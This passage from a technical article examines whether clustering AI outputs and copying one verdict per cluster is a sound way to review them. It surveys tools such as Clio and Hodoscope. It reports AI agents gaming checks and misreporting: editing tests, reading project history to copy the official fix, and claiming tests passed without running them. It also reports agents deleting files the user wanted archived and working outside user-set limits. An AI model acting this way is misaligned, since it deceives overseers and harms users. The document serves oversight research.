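Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) found a similar conflict between estimating accuracy and finding failures in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*. They used 17 models that classify computer code to compare ways of choosing items for experts to check. Choosing items by the model's uncertainty worked well for finding failures early, but accuracy estimates were more reliable when items were chosen by how unusual the model's internal representations of them were. Results varied considerably between tasks and models, so neither kind of measure is a safe default for every collection.

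### When the representative is the error

Finding an error can make the verdicts less accurate overall. Suppose the 20 errors are scattered and one of them is the random representative of its cluster. The reviewer correctly marks it as bad, and the computer copies that verdict to the other 199 outputs, all of which are good. The other 19 errors are still unseen, so the review produces 218 wrong verdicts, compared with 20 if the reviewer had seen no error.

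On average, the review rejects 20 × (1/200) × 199 = 19.9 good outputs in this way. But about nine times in ten it rejects none, and otherwise it rejects at least 199.

A reviewer who reads one item from a cluster can only estimate the cluster's error rate as 0% or 100%. *FailureScope* (2026), which uses clusters to diagnose weaknesses in language models, requires at least three tasks per cluster to estimate the failure rate reliably. Election auditors avoid the problem because, as Aslam and colleagues explain, they normally investigate more widely when they find a discrepancy in a precinct. They don't conclude that every other precinct in the county is corrupted.

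### Why accuracy, purity and kappa look good

If the reviewer misses all 20 errors, 9,980 of the 10,000 verdicts are still correct, so accuracy is 99.8%. If the reviewer finds one scattered error and the computer copies that verdict to the rest of the cluster, accuracy falls to 97.8%, even though this review found a serious error that the first one missed.

Purity has the same weakness. It is 99.8% whether the errors are scattered or all in one cluster of 200, because good outputs are the majority in every cluster. Giving the errors their own cluster raises purity by only 0.2 percentage points, to 100%, but it raises the chance of seeing an error from about 10% to certainty.

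Kappa compares agreement with what would be expected by chance, so it does give a warning in the simplest case. If the review marks everything good and misses all 20 errors, chance agreement is also 99.8% and kappa is 0. But the warning can disappear when there are other faults. Suppose that 2,000 more outputs are badly formatted and that the review correctly marks all of them bad, while still missing the 20 serious errors. Observed agreement is again 0.998. The review marks 20% of outputs bad and 20.2% deserve it, so chance agreement is

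0.20 × 0.202 + 0.80 × 0.798 = 0.679,

and kappa is (0.998 − 0.679)/(1 − 0.679), or 0.994. The review has found every formatting fault and no dangerous instruction, and its kappa is nearly perfect.

*Evaluation of clustering* describes an F measure that can penalise separating two similar items more heavily than grouping two dissimilar ones. The weighting depends on whether two items belong together, so it doesn't distinguish a dangerous instruction from a formatting fault.

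Calculating any of these measures requires the correct verdicts, which are usually known only for a sample. A random sample of 500 outputs has a 36% chance of containing none of the 20 serious errors. If it contains none and all the verdicts in it are correct, the measured accuracy will be 100%.

### Weighting errors by severity

A more useful measure counts each wrong verdict according to the harm it does. Let c be the harm from missing a serious error, measured in units of the harm from rejecting a good output. The total loss is then

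loss = c × (serious errors missed) + (good outputs rejected).

The next table uses c = 1,000.

| Result of the review | Serious errors missed | Good outputs rejected | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees no error | 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 20,000 |
| Errors scattered, reviewer sees one | 19 | 199 | 97.8% | 19,199 |
| Errors in one cluster of 200, reviewer sees one | 0 | 180 | 98.2% | 180 |
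| Errors in a cluster of their own | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The first and third rows show that accuracy and loss can favour different reviews. Accuracy is 1.6 percentage points higher when the reviewer misses every error, but the loss is more than 100 times as large. Even a review that rejected 500 good outputs while finding all 20 errors would have an accuracy of 95% and a loss of only 500.

The expected loss also shows how little 50 readings achieve. With no review at all, all 20 errors go unseen and the loss is 20,000. With scattered errors and random representatives, it is on average

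1,000 × 19.9 + 19.9 = 19,920,

a reduction of 0.4%. If the errors are all in one cluster of 200, the expected loss is 0.9 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 180 = 18,018, a reduction of 10%.

Someone has to choose the weight c, and the choice can change the conclusion. In the second row, the review catches one serious error but wrongly rejects 199 outputs, which reduces the loss only if c is above 199. With c = 100, seeing the error and copying the verdict would give a loss of 2,099, slightly worse than the 2,000 from missing the error.

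Two categories of harm may also be too few. Rambharat (2013) notes that if errors can have high, medium or low severity, the usual statistical model of error versus no error is not enough. According to a National Academies Press text, accounting auditors often have a natural measure of severity because they can compare the recorded amount with the correct one. AI outputs rarely have such a measure, so a reviewer must decide how to weigh a dangerous medical instruction against a lost but harmless answer.

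### What 50 clean readings rule out

In most reviews of this kind, the reviewer will see no serious error. What they can conclude about the collection from that depends on how they chose the items.

Suppose first that they read 50 outputs drawn at random from the whole collection. The usual formula for a margin of error is no help, because a sample without errors has an estimated standard deviation of zero, which would suggest no uncertainty at all. Instead, we can ask how high the error rate p could be before a clean sample became unlikely. The chance of k clean draws is (1 − p)ᵏ, and setting this to 5% gives

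p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k.

If k independent draws contain no errors, 3/k is approximately an upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate. This is the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report no serious complications, and applies it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

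For 50 draws the limit is 6%, or 5.8% without the approximation. A clean sample is therefore compatible with about 580 serious errors among the 10,000 outputs. Lowering the limit to the true rate of 0.2% would take about 1,500 clean readings, and lowering it to the rate of 8 in 100,000 reported in the ALE paper would take 37,500.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. Using the limit as an estimate can seem cautious but make a danger look smaller. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe how the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate, which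 was lower, implied 5.3%.

They recommend combining the sample with what is already known. For example, a reviewer's earlier experience might be equivalent to having seen one serious error in 500 outputs, a rate of 0.2%. After 50 more clean readings, the estimate falls only slightly, to 1/550, or 0.18%, and the expected number of errors in the collection falls from 20 to 18.

The rule of three doesn't work for medoids, because it requires every draw to have probability p of being an error. Suppose each of 50 clusters contains 101 identical good outputs and 99 identical errors at some distance from them. All 50 medoids are good, for the same reason as in the cluster with 20 errors. The rule would put the error rate below 6%, but the true rate is 49.5%. With random representatives, the chance of 50 clean readings from these clusters would be less than one in 100 trillion.

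If the reviewer reads one random item per cluster, the rule limits the simple average of the clusters' error rates. That average equals the error rate of the whole collection when the clusters are the same size, but otherwise the two can be very different. Suppose that half the outputs in the cluster of 5,100 are errors and that the 49 small clusters have none. The average of the cluster rates is then 1%, although 25.5% of all outputs are errors, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of seeing no errors.

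A reviewer who reads one output and finds no error learns even less about its cluster. With k = 1, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05, or 95%, for the cluster's error rate. If a cluster of 200 contained 190 errors, an output chosen at random would still be correct one time in 20. Any greater confidence in the 199 unread outputs has to come from evidence that the features group together items that deserve the same verdict.

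## How clusters are used to review AI outputs

Everyone in a Powergrading class answers the same question, so a grader can mark an answer from its text alone. AI outputs usually respond to many different prompts, so the right verdict depends on the prompt as well as the output, and two identical outputs can deserve opposite verdicts.

### One reply to three requests

Suppose an AI agent gives the same reply to three users:

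| | Request | Agent's reply | Deserved verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Please delete the reports folder | Done, I deleted the reports folder | right |
| B | Please archive the reports folder | Done, I deleted the reports folder | **serious error** |
| C | Remove the reports folder, we no longer need it | Done, I deleted the reports folder | right |

If the computer compares only the replies, it puts all three in one cluster because the replies are identical. A reviewer who reads A marks it right, and label propagation then approves B, where the agent destroyed files that the user wanted to keep. If the reviewer reads B instead and marks it wrong, label propagation wrongly rejects the other two.

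Adding the request to the text doesn't solve the problem. A and B now share seven of nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.78, because they differ only in "delete" and "archive". A and C should get the same verdict but share only six of 14 distinct words, an overlap of 0.43. The item closest to the serious error is still correct. The verdict depends on whether the agent's action fits the request, and comparing one item with another doesn't test that.

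Prompts also vary far more than quiz answers do. A collection of real conversations may include recipes, legal letters and computer code, and these differences in subject account for much of the distance between items. The clusters then mainly show a reviewer what people asked about.

Grading by cluster transfers best to AI outputs when developers run the same prompt many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so 100 runs can produce 100 different outputs. As in a quiz, all of them answer the same question, so only differences between the outputs can affect the verdict. An embedding can still miss a negation or a changed number. Such repetition is also rare in records of real use, though it is common in tests.

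### How Clio forms and names clusters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the pipeline that many later systems follow. They built it at Anthropic to study conversations with Claude, and note that others had already used similar methods on general text. It has five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences.
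2. An embedding model turns each of these descriptions into 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means groups the descriptions. It repeats the loop from the twelve-answer example, with centroids in place of medoids.
4. A stronger language model reads 50 random descriptions from each cluster and 50 nearby ones from outside it, then writes a name and a short summary for the cluster.
5. The same model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that people can browse.

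Tamkin and colleagues estimate that this costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. The first step accounts for $45 of that because it is the only one in which a model reads every conversation in full.

The question in the first step largely determines whether conversations are grouped by subject, by the user's prompting style, or by something else. A developer could also ask whether the agent did what the user wanted, which would separate A from B if the model answered correctly. But the model would then have already judged every item, and the clusters would only group the items by its judgements.

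Tamkin and colleagues checked the pipeline by hand and found that 96% of 200 descriptions were accurate. Most often, the faulty descriptions left out some of the user's requests in a long conversation, though they usually kept the more harmful ones. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster didn't clearly belong there. For example, a request to analyse a stock might end up in a cluster about business case studies.

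These figures measure how well conversations fit the topic of their cluster. A cluster about improving computer code could contain no misplaced conversations and still mix good advice with advice that introduces a security flaw. The 3% therefore does not estimate what share of verdicts would be wrong if a reviewer judged one conversation per cluster and applied that verdict to the rest.

A reviewer who looks only at cluster names also won't learn about a rare error. The naming model reads the descriptions of only 50 conversations in a cluster. If a cluster of 100 contains a single dangerous conversation, there is a 50% chance that the model reads its description, and in a cluster of 1,000 the chance is 5%. Even if the model does read it, it is instructed to write a name that reflects most of the descriptions, not just one or two.

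### What staff do with a suspicious cluster

Anthropic compares Clio to Google Trends, which shows what large numbers of people search for. Anthropic's safety staff also use Clio to look for misuse. When a cluster looks suspicious, a few authorised people investigate the conversations and accounts in it. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic does not automatically act against users based on clusters alone, because some people in a suspicious cluster may have done nothing wrong.

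In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the investigation found that the accounts were working together, which was a violation. The evidence was the size and uniformity of the cluster. A reviewer who read one representative conversation would have found it harmless, and copying that verdict to the rest would have cleared the whole network, however pure the cluster was.

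Staff also used clusters to check Anthropic's automatic classifiers for harmful content. A language model gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two were fairly closely correlated, at 0.71. In a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations, which suggested that they were missing some harmful ones. Staff can use the average score to choose which clusters to review, but not to identify which of the unflagged conversations are harmful.

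Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio finds only patterns that run through many conversations, so it can't be relied on to catch an isolated case of extreme misuse. They keep the number of clusters secret because knowing it would help people work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

Rare patterns can disappear even when they form their own cluster. To protect users' privacy, Clio normally deletes clusters with too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. In the example with 10,000 outputs, a reviewer was certain to see a serious error if all 20 errors had a cluster to themselves, but a minimum size of 50 would remove that cluster before anyone saw it. Anthropic turns this rule off when it uses Clio for safety investigations, but anyone who reuses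 the standard pipeline should check whether it is on.

### Sorting agent sessions and single steps

Three systems from autumn 2026 apply clustering or a close substitute to newer collections. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters to describe AI agents' sessions. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) clusters the individual steps of agents' runs, such as messages and tool calls. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) has a language model sort documents into topics without using embeddings. The table compares the three with Clio.

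| System | What a model reads | What a person can read | How verdicts arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Every conversation, then samples of descriptions | Cluster names, and conversations in suspicious clusters | Staff investigate conversations and accounts |
| TraceDance | Every session in a sample of 20,000 | Cluster names | A separate search finds candidates, and a model checks each one |
| Taxi | A small sample of steps from each cluster | Cluster names and any step | Users follow up clusters that look odd |
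| Calliope | Every document, then its summary at each level | Topics and their sizes | None |

All four use clusters to describe a collection or guide attention. None copies a person's verdict on one item to the rest of its cluster, so even if they work very well for their purpose, that doesn't show that label propagation is safe.

TraceDance shows how separate the two tasks can be. Min and colleagues took 10,000 sessions each from a coding agent, Claude Code, and a general-purpose agent, OpenClaw. They had a model write one short phrase about each session's domain and another about its type of task. Following Clio, they then embedded the phrases and grouped the domains and task types separately, into 20 clusters each. With 10,000 sessions, the average cluster has 500, which is suitable for a chart of what people use agents for.

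The descriptions also leave out the later part of some long sessions. When an agent's history becomes too long, its software may replace the history with a summary and continue from there. For these sessions, the model described only the conversation before the first summary. If an agent deleted the wrong folder after that point, the deletion could not affect which cluster the session was put in.

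Min and colleagues therefore use a different method to find bad behaviour, such as an agent claiming that tests passed without running them. A program searches the traces, the full records of agents' runs, for events that suggest the behaviour. A model then reads each candidate and confirms or rejects it. In a sample of 100 confirmed cases, both human annotators agreed in 84 that the agent had behaved as described. In the other 16, at least one annotator did not confirm the behaviour, even though the model had judged each case separately.

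### What Taxi's clusters found

Taxi's simplest version skips Clio's descriptions and embeds the text of each step directly. It then runs k-means, and a language model names each cluster from a few steps near the centroid. New steps join the cluster with the nearest centroid. This is practical for millions of steps because the language model reads only a few from each cluster.

Dar reports five problems that users found this way. In one, a search tool failed to match valid patterns and returned no results. The agents usually tried something else and often finished their tasks, so no single run looked faulty. The problem became visible in a cluster of similar "nothing found" results. The other clusters contained repeated login failures from an expired credential, attempts to use a program that wasn't installed, unnecessary lookups of the same fact, and work outside the limits a user had set.

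All five are recurring problems, the kind clustering has the best chance of helping with. But the reports are anecdotes, and no comparison shows how quickly users would have found the problems another way. Researchers have made such comparisons for another tool, Hodoscope.

Some of these clusters would be fairly safe to judge as a whole. If every step contains the same message about an expired credential, the reviewer can decide the verdict from that message alone. Clusters of work outside a user's limits are less safe to judge this way, because the reviewer has to know what each user allowed.

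Dar lists several limits. Steps may contain long blocks of code that have little to do with what the user wants to learn, and the settings are hard to choose. Agents' behaviour can also change, so clusters formed on old runs may no longer suit new ones. In a more thorough version, an AI agent examines and revises the clusters before naming them. The agent is instructed to read steps at the edge of each cluster as well as near the centre, because incoherence shows up at the edge.

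### Clusters with right and wrong verdicts

One of Dar's analyses can be used to estimate the effect of copying one verdict to a whole cluster. Four AI agents judged whether each of 2,737 warnings from programs that scan code for security flaws was real. Dar grouped the agents' runs by the subject of their final step, such as web page code or network settings, and compared the agents' decisions with the known answers.

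The eight clusters that Dar lists contain 6,915 runs, after leaving out one code collection with doubtful answers. The share of correct decisions ranges from 24% to 88%, and in three clusters it is between 45% and 48%. Suppose a reviewer checked one random run per cluster and copied its verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", to the rest of the cluster. Summing 2np(1 − p) over the clusters, where n is the number of runs in a cluster and p is the share that are correct, gives about 2,700 expected errors, or 39% of all verdicts. If every checked run came from its cluster's majority, there would still be about 2,180 errors, or 32%.

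Marking every run correct would mislabel 45% of them, so the clusters contain some information about correctness. They are useful for finding subjects that agents handle badly. But they mix correct and incorrect runs far too much for a reviewer to judge a particular run by its cluster, and Dar doesn't suggest using them for that.

Grouping runs by what the agents did might not help. Dar measured how similar two runs were in their mix of actions, on a scale where 1 means the same mix. Runs by two different models on the same warning had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for runs by one model on two different warnings. When two models disagreed about a warning, their runs were only 0.022 less similar than when they agreed.

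In one case, two agents with the same task read the same three files in the same order and searched for the same pattern. One then reported a security flaw and the other a false alarm. A reviewer who grouped the runs by these actions would have put a right decision and a wrong one in the same cluster.

### Finding the intruder

Calliope groups documents by prompting a language model repeatedly instead of measuring distances between embeddings. The model first writes a summary and a few keywords for each document. It then proposes topics from a list of the most common keywords and assigns each summary to one of those topics. The process can repeat within each topic to create narrower ones.

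This avoids some of the problems with embeddings, since a model that reads a summary can detect the word "not". But the topics come from common keywords, so a rare error is unlikely to get its own topic. It either joins a common topic or goes into a leftover group for summaries that don't fit, much like the misfit cluster in Powergrading. The process also costs more. Cohen and colleagues estimate about $175 for a dataset of over a million short requests, compared with $40 for Urania, a variant of Clio with formal privacy guarantees.

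In one test of the results, a judge, usually a language model, saw five documents from one cluster and one from another, and had to find the intruder. A random guess is right one time in six. Calliope and Urania did about equally well on this test. Calliope did better on a second test, in which the judge had to match documents to the right cluster description.

The intruder test is a sensible check of whether a cluster has a recognisable theme. It can't show that the members deserve the same verdict, because the intruder always comes from another cluster. In the earlier cluster of 180 good outputs and 20 serious errors, five random members include at least one error about 41% of the time. A judge who picked the dangerous instruction would be marked wrong, because the expected answer is the item from the other cluster.

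Cohen and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing clusters with existing labels. If film reviews are labelled as positive or negative but the aim is to group them by genre, good clusters won't match the labels. Conversely, a reviewer of AI outputs needs clusters that match the verdicts but may have only clusters based on topic.

They also caution against scores that measure how close together a cluster's members are. When such a score uses the same embeddings that formed the clusters, a good result is to be expected and needn't mean that the clusters are useful.

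### One judgement for 58 runs

The closest example to cluster-then-label review is in *Semantic Feature Analysis* by David, Mulian and colleagues (2026), who aim to repair ambiguous instructions for AI agents. When nobody has marked an agent's runs as successes or failures, they repeat one task many times, embed the outputs and cluster them. A language model names the clusters, and an expert or another model judges which one is desirable. They write, "That single judgement then labels every run in the cluster."

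All the runs have the same prompt, so this is the favourable case. The example is an agent that controls access to protected resources, with the instructions "Users are generally allowed. Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted." These don't make clear whether to reject a user who has only one of the two faults. David and colleagues asked the agent 100 times whether to admit Trudy, a test user who was authorised but untrusted, and got 98 valid runs.

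| Cluster | Runs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted" | 58 | The user marked it desirable |
| "Apology and refusal" | 37 | Not chosen |
| Three clusters with one run each | 3 | Treated as negligible |

The language model named each cluster from a sample of three runs. The largest cluster had 58 runs, so at least 55 of them were not used to name it. If one of the 58 contained a serious error, the chance that the sample included it was 3/58, or about 5%.

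The example also shows how a judgement can go wrong even when the clusters are good. David and colleagues say the expected outcome was to reject Trudy. But the rule in the chosen cluster's name would admit her, since she has only one of the two faults. If the name is accurate and the expected outcome is correct, the user marked 58 wrong decisions as desirable and passed over 37 right ones. A single judgement would then have mislabelled 95 of the 98 runs, even if both clusters were perfectly pure.

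A later check in the method would not catch this mistake. The computer trains a decision tree to predict the labels from features of the outputs, and normally continues only if the tree predicts well enough. But a tree can separate the two clusters equally well whichever one the user prefers.

The repair may still have been correct. A language model wrote new instructions, one of which tells the agent to refuse anyone who is either unauthorised or untrusted, and the agent's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.87. When the purpose is to find an ambiguity, noticing that the runs fall into two groups may matter more than labelling every run correctly. But if the purpose were to produce labels, the 95 wrong ones would be errors in the review's final output.

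### What the three single runs could cost

Ignoring three runs out of 98 is reasonable if the aim is to find the main interpretations of an instruction, but it is much riskier in a safety review. Suppose that in one of the three, the agent admitted Trudy and also gave her administrator rights. Clustering would have separated this rare error from everything else, which is the best it can do, and the reviewer would miss it only because the cluster was small.

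One such error in 98 runs is a rate of about 1%, or roughly 1,000 errors if the agent handled 100,000 similar requests. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.03% to 5.6%, or roughly 26 to 5,600 errors. Even 26 errors could be serious for a system that protects confidential records.

Reading the three single runs would have taken three more judgements. Skipping them is worthwhile only if the effort of reading them outweighs the expected loss, which is the earlier weight of 1,000 for a missed serious error times the chance that one of them contains such an error. At a chance of 1%, the expected loss is 10, the same as wrongly rejecting ten good outputs. A reviewer who has to save time would do better to skip a few more readings in the cluster of 58 than to skip these three.

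Reading the runs that end up in clusters of their own takes longer in large collections. If 3% of 100,000 runs were like this, a reviewer would have 3,000 to read. The Powergrading projection had the same problem with unmatched answers. Most of the single-run clusters might be harmless oddities, but their small size alone doesn't make them negligible, and their number is a reason to set aside time for them or to read a sample.

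David and colleagues also tested their method on four benchmarks, where it had the best average rank among eight approaches. The benchmarks already included a pass or failure label for each run, so the researchers skipped clustering the outputs and making one judgement per cluster. The results therefore don't show whether copying a judgement across a cluster works.

### Do clusters match human groups of errors?

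Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, compared automatic clusters with groups made by people. They collected 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation, arithmetic and answering medical questions. Human annotators explained what was wrong with each output and grouped similar faults. The researchers also had a language model explain the faults, then clustered its explanations using several methods.

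The researchers measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index. This is the share of item pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart, corrected for chance. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

A small example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a person sorts ten errors into two groups of five, and the computer does the same except that it exchanges one error from each group. Its clusters have a purity of 0.8. They place 12 pairs together that the person also placed together, compared with 20 for perfect agreement and 8.9 expected by chance, so the index is

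(12 − 8.9) / (20 − 8.9) = 0.28.

The classical clustering methods scored far below this on the real errors:

| Method | Real errors | Artificial errors |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Agglomerative clustering, which merges the closest groups step by step | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Gaussian mixture, which allows clusters of different shapes | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions | 0.01 | 0.13 |
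| Language models grouping the errors directly | 0.07–0.17 | 0.01–0.83 |

Some methods need the number of clusters in advance. Chirkova and colleagues supplied the number the annotators had used, which a reviewer would not have. The artificial errors came from a list of fault types that a language model had reworded many times, so each type formed a clear group. Scores on these errors were usually much higher, so a developer who tested a pipeline only on such data would overestimate its performance.

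The disagreement may not all come from the clustering methods. The model's explanations matched the human ones only about two-thirds of the time, so some errors had misleading descriptions before clustering began. The datasets were small, with 9 to 38 faulty outputs each. The classical methods used embeddings from BERT, an older language model. People can also reasonably group errors in different ways.

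Wrong explanations can't be the only reason for the low index scores, though. On school arithmetic, the language model GPT-4o explained 88% of the errors correctly, yet its clusters had an index of only 0.04. On pizza orders that a computer had to interpret, it explained 94% correctly and reached 0.41, the best result for any dataset. Even there, an automatic report put wrong toppings and wrong variable names under one heading, "Entity Mislabeling", although the annotator had kept them apart.

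The low scores reflect how poorly the clusters separate types of fault. They don't show how often clustering mixes good outputs with bad ones, because all 297 outputs were faulty. Mixing types of fault matters when some are much worse than others. If a reviewer reads an output that leaves out a pizza topping and marks its cluster as a minor problem, an output with an allergy error in the same cluster gets the same mark.

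## Tests of whether clusters lead reviewers to rare failures

Researchers need a collection with known failures to test whether clusters lead reviewers to failures sooner, so that they can count how many items a reviewer reads before reaching the first one. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) ran such a test in *Hodoscope* on more than 63,000 steps from AI agents' runs. Software testers had asked the same question much earlier, using programs with known faults.

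Hodoscope is a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. An automatic judge can miss such behaviour even when it is given the relevant step. In one case, an agent that had to fix a bug ran `git log`, which lists the recorded changes to a project's code, and found the official fix there. When Zhong and colleagues showed this step to the language model Claude Opus 4.6, it described the step as "a routine investigation step". It flagged the problem only after they had described the trick. They conclude that people should decide what counts as misbehaviour, and that software should help them find the steps worth reading.

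### How Hodoscope chooses what to show

Hodoscope starts much like Clio, but works on single tool calls instead of whole conversations:

1. A language model summarises each step in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers.
3. A method called t-SNE places the summaries on a flat map and tries to keep similar ones close together.
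4. The program compares how densely different groups of runs fill each part of the map.

A group might be all the runs of one model, or all the runs on one version of a task. For group g and a point x on the map, the program calculates

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − (1/(K − 1)) × Σ f_h(x),

where f_g(x) is the density of group g's steps around x, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every other group h. The result is high where group g does something often and the other groups on average do it rarely.

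Suppose one model looks through old versions of the code in 17% of its steps, compared with an average of 1% for the other models, and reads a file in 30% of its steps, compared with 29% for the others. If we use these shares in place of densities, the difference is 16 percentage points for looking through old versions and 1 for reading files. The larger difference draws the reviewer's attention to the old versions, even though reading files is more common.

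A reviewer can explore the map in a web browser, where red marks the areas with a large positive difference, and click on any point to read the original step. Hodoscope can also produce a reading list. It starts with the step that has the highest weight, which depends on the difference Δ, and then repeatedly adds the step with the highest score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest step already on the list.

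The weight is 0.1 where the difference is zero and rises to 1 where it is greatest. Suppose one step is already on the list, and step A is 4 units away from it in an area where the groups don't differ. Steps B and C are both in the most distinctive area, 2 units and 0.1 units away. Multiplying weight by distance gives A, B and C scores of 0.4, 2 and 0.1, so B comes next. A would come next if steps were ranked by distance alone, and B and C would tie if they were ranked by weight alone, although C probably repeats what the reviewer has just read.

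### Three collections with known misbehaviour

Zhong and colleagues used three collections of runs on coding tasks. In each, they looked for misbehaviour in one target group and compared that group with one or more others.

| Collection | Target group | Compared with | Steps in target group | Misbehaving steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14 other models | 940 | 163 (17.3%) |
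| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks | GPT-5 on the original tasks | 26,375 | 297 (1.1%) |
| iQuest/SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 | Four other models | 4,006 | 132 (3.3%) |

In Commit0, an agent has to rewrite code that the benchmark's designers removed from a project. In ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by changing the tests that check its work. In SWE-bench, agents have to repair known software faults. The first evaluation of iQuest-Coder-V1 used outdated files in which the project's history still included the later repairs.

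A fixed rule replaced the human reviewer for the measurements. On ImpossibleBench, any step that edited a test file counted as misbehaviour, and on the other two, any step that looked into the project's history did. The measure is the rank of the first such step in the reading order, so a rank of 4 means the reviewer reads three other steps first. Zhong and colleagues repeated each measurement ten times, using a different random half of the steps each time.

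The rule misses other kinds of cheating, so a person might find a problem sooner than the rank suggests. It also relies on the reviewer recognising misbehaviour on sight, which is doubtful for a lone `git log` command, which Claude Opus 4.6 had passed as routine. But a human reviewer can also see on the map that one model runs such commands far more often than the rest.

### Readings before the first misbehaviour

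The table gives the average rank of the first misbehaving step for seven reading orders. Lower is better.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest/SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope with older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN clustering, tuned on the answers | 4 | 20 | 87 |
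| Steps spread evenly over the map | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Compared with a random order, Hodoscope reduces the number of readings by a factor of 6 on Commit0, about 10 on iQuest/SWE-bench and 23 on ImpossibleBench. The random ranks are about what we would expect. If m of n steps misbehave, a random order reaches the first one after an average of

(n + 1)/(m + 1)

readings, which gives 5.7, 88.5 and 30.1 for the three collections.

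Failures in all three collections are more common than the serious errors discussed earlier. By the same formula, a reviewer reading 10,000 outputs in random order would need an average of 476 readings to find the first of 20 errors. On Commit0, a reviewer would find a failure quickly by almost any method. Hodoscope gained most on ImpossibleBench, where failures are hardest to find by random reading, but this doesn't tell us whether the gain would keep growing as failures became rarer.

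The ranks also apply only if the reviewer starts with the right group. Zhong and colleagues chose MiniMax-M2.5 because it was the best-performing model with freely available weights at the time. A reviewer without such a reason might have to look at the first few steps for each of the 15 models, though that is still a small number of readings.

Finding one misbehaving step is also far from judging every step. The first 20 steps on Hodoscope's list for ImpossibleBench include an average of 1.2 misbehaving ones, compared with 0.2 in a random order. The list is ordered to show the reviewer many kinds of behaviour, so the steps after each discovery are chosen to show something different. A reviewer who has found one altered test must search for the others separately.

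### Why spreading out the readings did badly

Of the seven reading orders, the one closest to one judgement per cluster spreads readings evenly over the map. It starts with one step and repeatedly adds the step furthest from those already chosen, so each part of the map gets a reading before any part gets many. None of the orders copied a verdict from one step to others, so the experiment doesn't test label propagation directly. The connection to cluster-then-label review is an inference, but both methods rely on the idea that a reviewer who has read one item from every region has seen everything important.

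On these collections, spreading out the readings was no better than reading at random and probably worse. Zhong and colleagues write that it did worse on two of the three, but their averages are worse on all three. The results varied a lot between the ten repetitions, with standard deviations of 8, 107 and 30. The gap on iQuest/SWE-bench, 40 readings against 29, is 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. The gaps on Commit0 and ImpossibleBench are 2.0 and 1.7 standard errors.

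A likely reason is that the method prioritizes isolated steps. An agent's run contains many odd but harmless steps, such as a mistyped command or an unusual file, and these lie far from everything else on the map. The misbehaving steps were similar, so they lay close together. A reader who spreads out the readings therefore reads many harmless oddities and only a few steps from the dense area where the cheating is.

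The ranks of 11, 149 and 40 are evidence against assuming that wide coverage of a collection is enough to find its failures, but they do not predict how cluster-then-label review would perform. If a reviewer read one random member of each cluster, the oddities might share a few clusters instead of each requiring a separate reading. A reviewer who read medoids would avoid most oddities.

HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions, did better on two of the collections but much worse on the third. Zhong and colleagues clustered only the comparison groups' steps, then ranked the target group's steps from worst to best fit with those clusters. Like Hodoscope, this method uses the difference between groups, but it can't distinguish a one-off oddity from a habit. Both lie outside the comparison groups' clusters, although only a habit forms a dense area of its own.

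HDBSCAN also requires a minimum cluster size, which a reviewer has to choose before knowing where the failures are. Zhong and colleagues instead tried many values and kept the one that gave the best rank on each collection. The best values were 128 for Commit0, 256 for ImpossibleBench and 2 for iQuest/SWE-bench, which differ too much to give a reviewer much guidance. Even with the best value, the average rank on iQuest/SWE-bench was 87, three times that of a random order.

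### When comparing groups helps

Without the comparison between groups, Hodoscope prioritizes whatever the target group does most often. This was enough on Commit0, where the first step on the list was still a misbehaving one, and on iQuest/SWE-bench, where the average rank rose only from 3 to 4. The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where it reduced the rank from 62 to 4.

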